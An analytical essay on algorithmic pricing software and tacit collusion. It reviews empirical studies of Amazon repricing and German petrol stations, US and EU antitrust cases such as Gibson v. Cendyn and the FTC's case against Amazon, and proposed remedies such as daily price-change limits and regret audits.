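Merchants on Amazon often sell the same product, and most sales go to the offer that Amazon features, usually the cheapest. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that when these merchants started using repricing software, their prices fell by 16.9% and market prices fell by 9.7%.

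Most of the rules merchants chose undercut the cheapest rival until the price reached a minimum set by the merchant. Two such rules drive each other down to their minimum prices. To avoid staying there, some merchants use a resetting rule, which returns to a high price when it reaches the minimum or during the night. When a merchant adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

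A merchant might start resetting just when prices were about to recover anyway, so Musolff also used a technical fault. The software company's queue sometimes became so long, mostly because of activity on unrelated products, that planned resets didn't happen. On days when a reset went through, the merchant's own price was 7.7% higher than on days when it failed, and its competitors' prices were 1.2% higher on average. This is good evidence that rivals raise their prices in response, although the immediate effect is small. The evidence comes from one company's clients, and resetting was still rare in the data.

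Where prices fall in small steps and then jump, Musolff finds that a model of merchants choosing among the available repricing rules fits the data better than Maskin and Tirole's model of Edgeworth cycles, which produces a similar pattern. Firms in Maskin and Tirole's model randomise over when to raise the price, but the repricing software can't do this, and in the clearest examples the same merchant always raises its price first. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price.

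This is the field evidence closest to the mechanism that makes low prices unstable in the theory. When a merchant uses a rule that undercuts its rival by a cent, its price rises and falls with the rival's. If such a rule has brought the merchant's price to its minimum, the rival can raise both prices by resetting its own, and it loses very few sales by doing this at night. If the merchant had instead fixed its price at the minimum, that price would not rise, and the rival would gain nothing by resetting.

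### How well the markets match the models

The proofs about revisable rules depend on how fast rules react, how long they last and whether rivals can work them out.

| Market | Reaction to a rival's price | How often firms revise their rules | Whether rivals could infer the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online retailers** | Two to three days after a weekly price change | Not observed | Prices are public, but responses are irregular |
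| **German petrol stations** | Often immediate once both have adopted | Not observed, and learning software may have no fixed rule | Prices are public, but the software is not |
| **Merchants on Amazon** | A few minutes in one closely studied case | Recorded by the software company | Probably, since most software offers the same few rules |

Brown and MacKay write that firms seldom update their pricing rules, even when the rules change prices quickly. Some of their evidence comes from advertising by software companies, one of which tells customers to "set it and forget it".

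Better data on how often firms revise their rules would not settle whether high prices are inevitable. At an interest rate of 5%, β is about 0.996 for a firm that revises its rule every month and about 0.91 for one that revises every two years. At both values, the two-price theorem's prediction of the monopoly price depends on the Markov assumption. To test that assumption, researchers would need to know what a firm expects to happen after it makes an offer.

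Above all, none of the studies shows whether the firms could have stayed at low prices. Suppose margins at two petrol stations rise by 38% and stay there. The price record would be the same under the standard repeated game, where the stations have moved from one equilibrium to another, and the two-price revision model, where they have left a price that could not last.

Pairs of stations that kept their prices competitive for many years would be evidence against the second account, but an average price increase doesn't show how many such pairs there were. To identify one, a researcher would also have to estimate the competitive price from costs and demand, and know that each station could choose a rule that responds to the other's price.

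### Why the law needs an agreement

The main American and European rules against price-fixing apply to coordination between firms. If the low price is also an equilibrium, a sudden move to a high price raises suspicion that the firms talked, because something must have caused them to switch. If the low price is not an equilibrium, each firm may simply have chosen the rule that was best for it, so the high price is weaker evidence of an agreement.

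In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. As Sethi explains, the Supreme Court said in 1993 that firms do not break this law merely by recognising their shared interest in high prices and acting on it. Recent cases have mostly concerned competitors that use the same software.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that competing hotels had not made an unlawful agreement by subscribing to the same pricing service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a similar case that also concerned Cendyn's software. Its opinion, by Judge McKee (2026), reversed the dismissal of a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels.

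According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels*, the difference was that the guests had plausibly alleged that the software combined rivals' private data. The lower court had found no such allegation in the same complaint (Holland & Knight, 2026). The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't decide whether the hotels fixed prices. It also offers little help against two firms that buy different software, use only public prices and never communicate.

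The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon, which Stacy Mitchell describes in Washington Monthly, comes closer to that situation. One algorithm allegedly matched competitors' price cuts to the penny without undercutting them and followed their increases too, which is tit-for-tat used by a very large firm. Another, called Project Nessie, allegedly predicted when rivals would follow a price increase, and allegedly earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018. Amazon denies the allegations, and the trial is due in March 2027.

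The commission accuses Amazon of both unfair competition and illegally maintaining a monopoly, and neither charge requires an agreement. Sethi notes that the court treated Project Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, which the Federal Trade Commission Act covers only if the firm intended to harm competition. Two small firms that each chose tit-for-tat to increase their own profits would be much harder to hold liable.

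State laws go further in some respects. A new California law applies outside housing and doesn't require firms to have shared private information, but Mitchell explains that it covers only cases where a platform coerces sellers into using the same tool. *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that a federal court had blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting.

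Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies using a shared booking system could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice if they knew of a message announcing a cap on discounts and did not distance themselves from it.

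Even this broader concept requires some form of contact or shared understanding. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. They also described two measures that Germany's Monopolies Commission proposed in 2018 in case evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. One would make firms that break competition rules prove that their algorithm did not contribute. The other would extend liability under Article 101 to technical experts who help create collusive algorithms.

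### Is a pricing rule an offer?

Some lawyers argue that courts should treat separately chosen rules as an agreement. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, revives Judge Richard Posner's idea that a price increase is an offer that rivals accept by matching it. This closely resembles the offer of tit-for-tat in the two-price proof. The standard objection, from the antitrust lawyer Donald Turner, is that a court can't order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices and has no good way to set prices itself. Fisher replies that a court can at least forbid firms from sharing an algorithm that keeps prices high.

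Sethi extends this argument to firms with separate algorithms. On this view, the law tolerates ordinary tacit collusion because parallel prices are ambiguous evidence and courts have no practical remedy. When algorithms set prices, experts can read the code or test it in a simulated market, and a court can then ban the features that raise prices.

Testing in a simulated market would probably expose Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, because they punish price cuts. But Sethi's test is designed to detect reward and punishment, so Asker and colleagues' algorithms, which have no memory and reached high prices by mistake, would pass.

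A court ban on rules that respond to rivals' prices would have limits too. Firms in the two-price game would have to set prices directly, which would make always charging p_C an equilibrium again, but high prices would still be possible. The ban would also stop a shop from automatically matching a rival's sale.

In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, Gardner and Londoño (2026) argue that existing law is adequate. They compare software that uses only public data to an in-house analyst, and say that such software helps small sellers compete with large ones. They think enforcement has worked where software has pooled private data. In a settlement with the US government, the rental software company RealPage accepted restrictions on its use of landlords' non-public data, which must now be at least a year old.

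This is a reasonable answer to worries about shared data, but it doesn't help when high prices come from independent rules and public information. For those cases, Gardner and Londoño rely mainly on new competitors. They point out that collusion in simulations weakens when new firms can enter the market, and they warn against drawing conclusions from artificial conditions. But the German petrol stations were in a real market, and margins rose in areas with only two or three stations, where a new competitor may take years to arrive.

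### Slower prices and regret audits

Mitchell proposes limiting firms to one price change a day, so that algorithms can't respond to each other within minutes. This would remove much of the advantage of a faster firm, but it would do less against tit-for-tat. A firm using a rule that copies its rival's price from the day before, and that stays in force for ten weeks, could still match an undercut on 69 of the 70 days.

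Another approach is to audit algorithms for regret, the profit a seller missed by not charging a better price. Learners without swap regret end up at competitive prices when they face each other, a result that Quanta Magazine credits to a 2024 paper by Hartline and two graduate students. An auditor could therefore check a seller's past prices for regret without finding an agreement or interpreting the code.

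In the two-price game, suppose both firms use tit-for-tat and have charged p_M in every round. Each has earned 2 per round but would have earned 3 by charging p_C against the rival's recorded prices, so each has a regret of 1 per round and fails the audit. Two firms that always charge p_C have no regret and pass.

A firm that failed the audit could fairly object that it would never have earned 3 for long, because its rival would have matched the lower price. The audit deliberately leaves out the rival's response, because the expectation of that response is what keeps the price high. In a real market, the auditor would also have to estimate what the firm would have earned at prices it never charged, which requires good information about its costs and customers.
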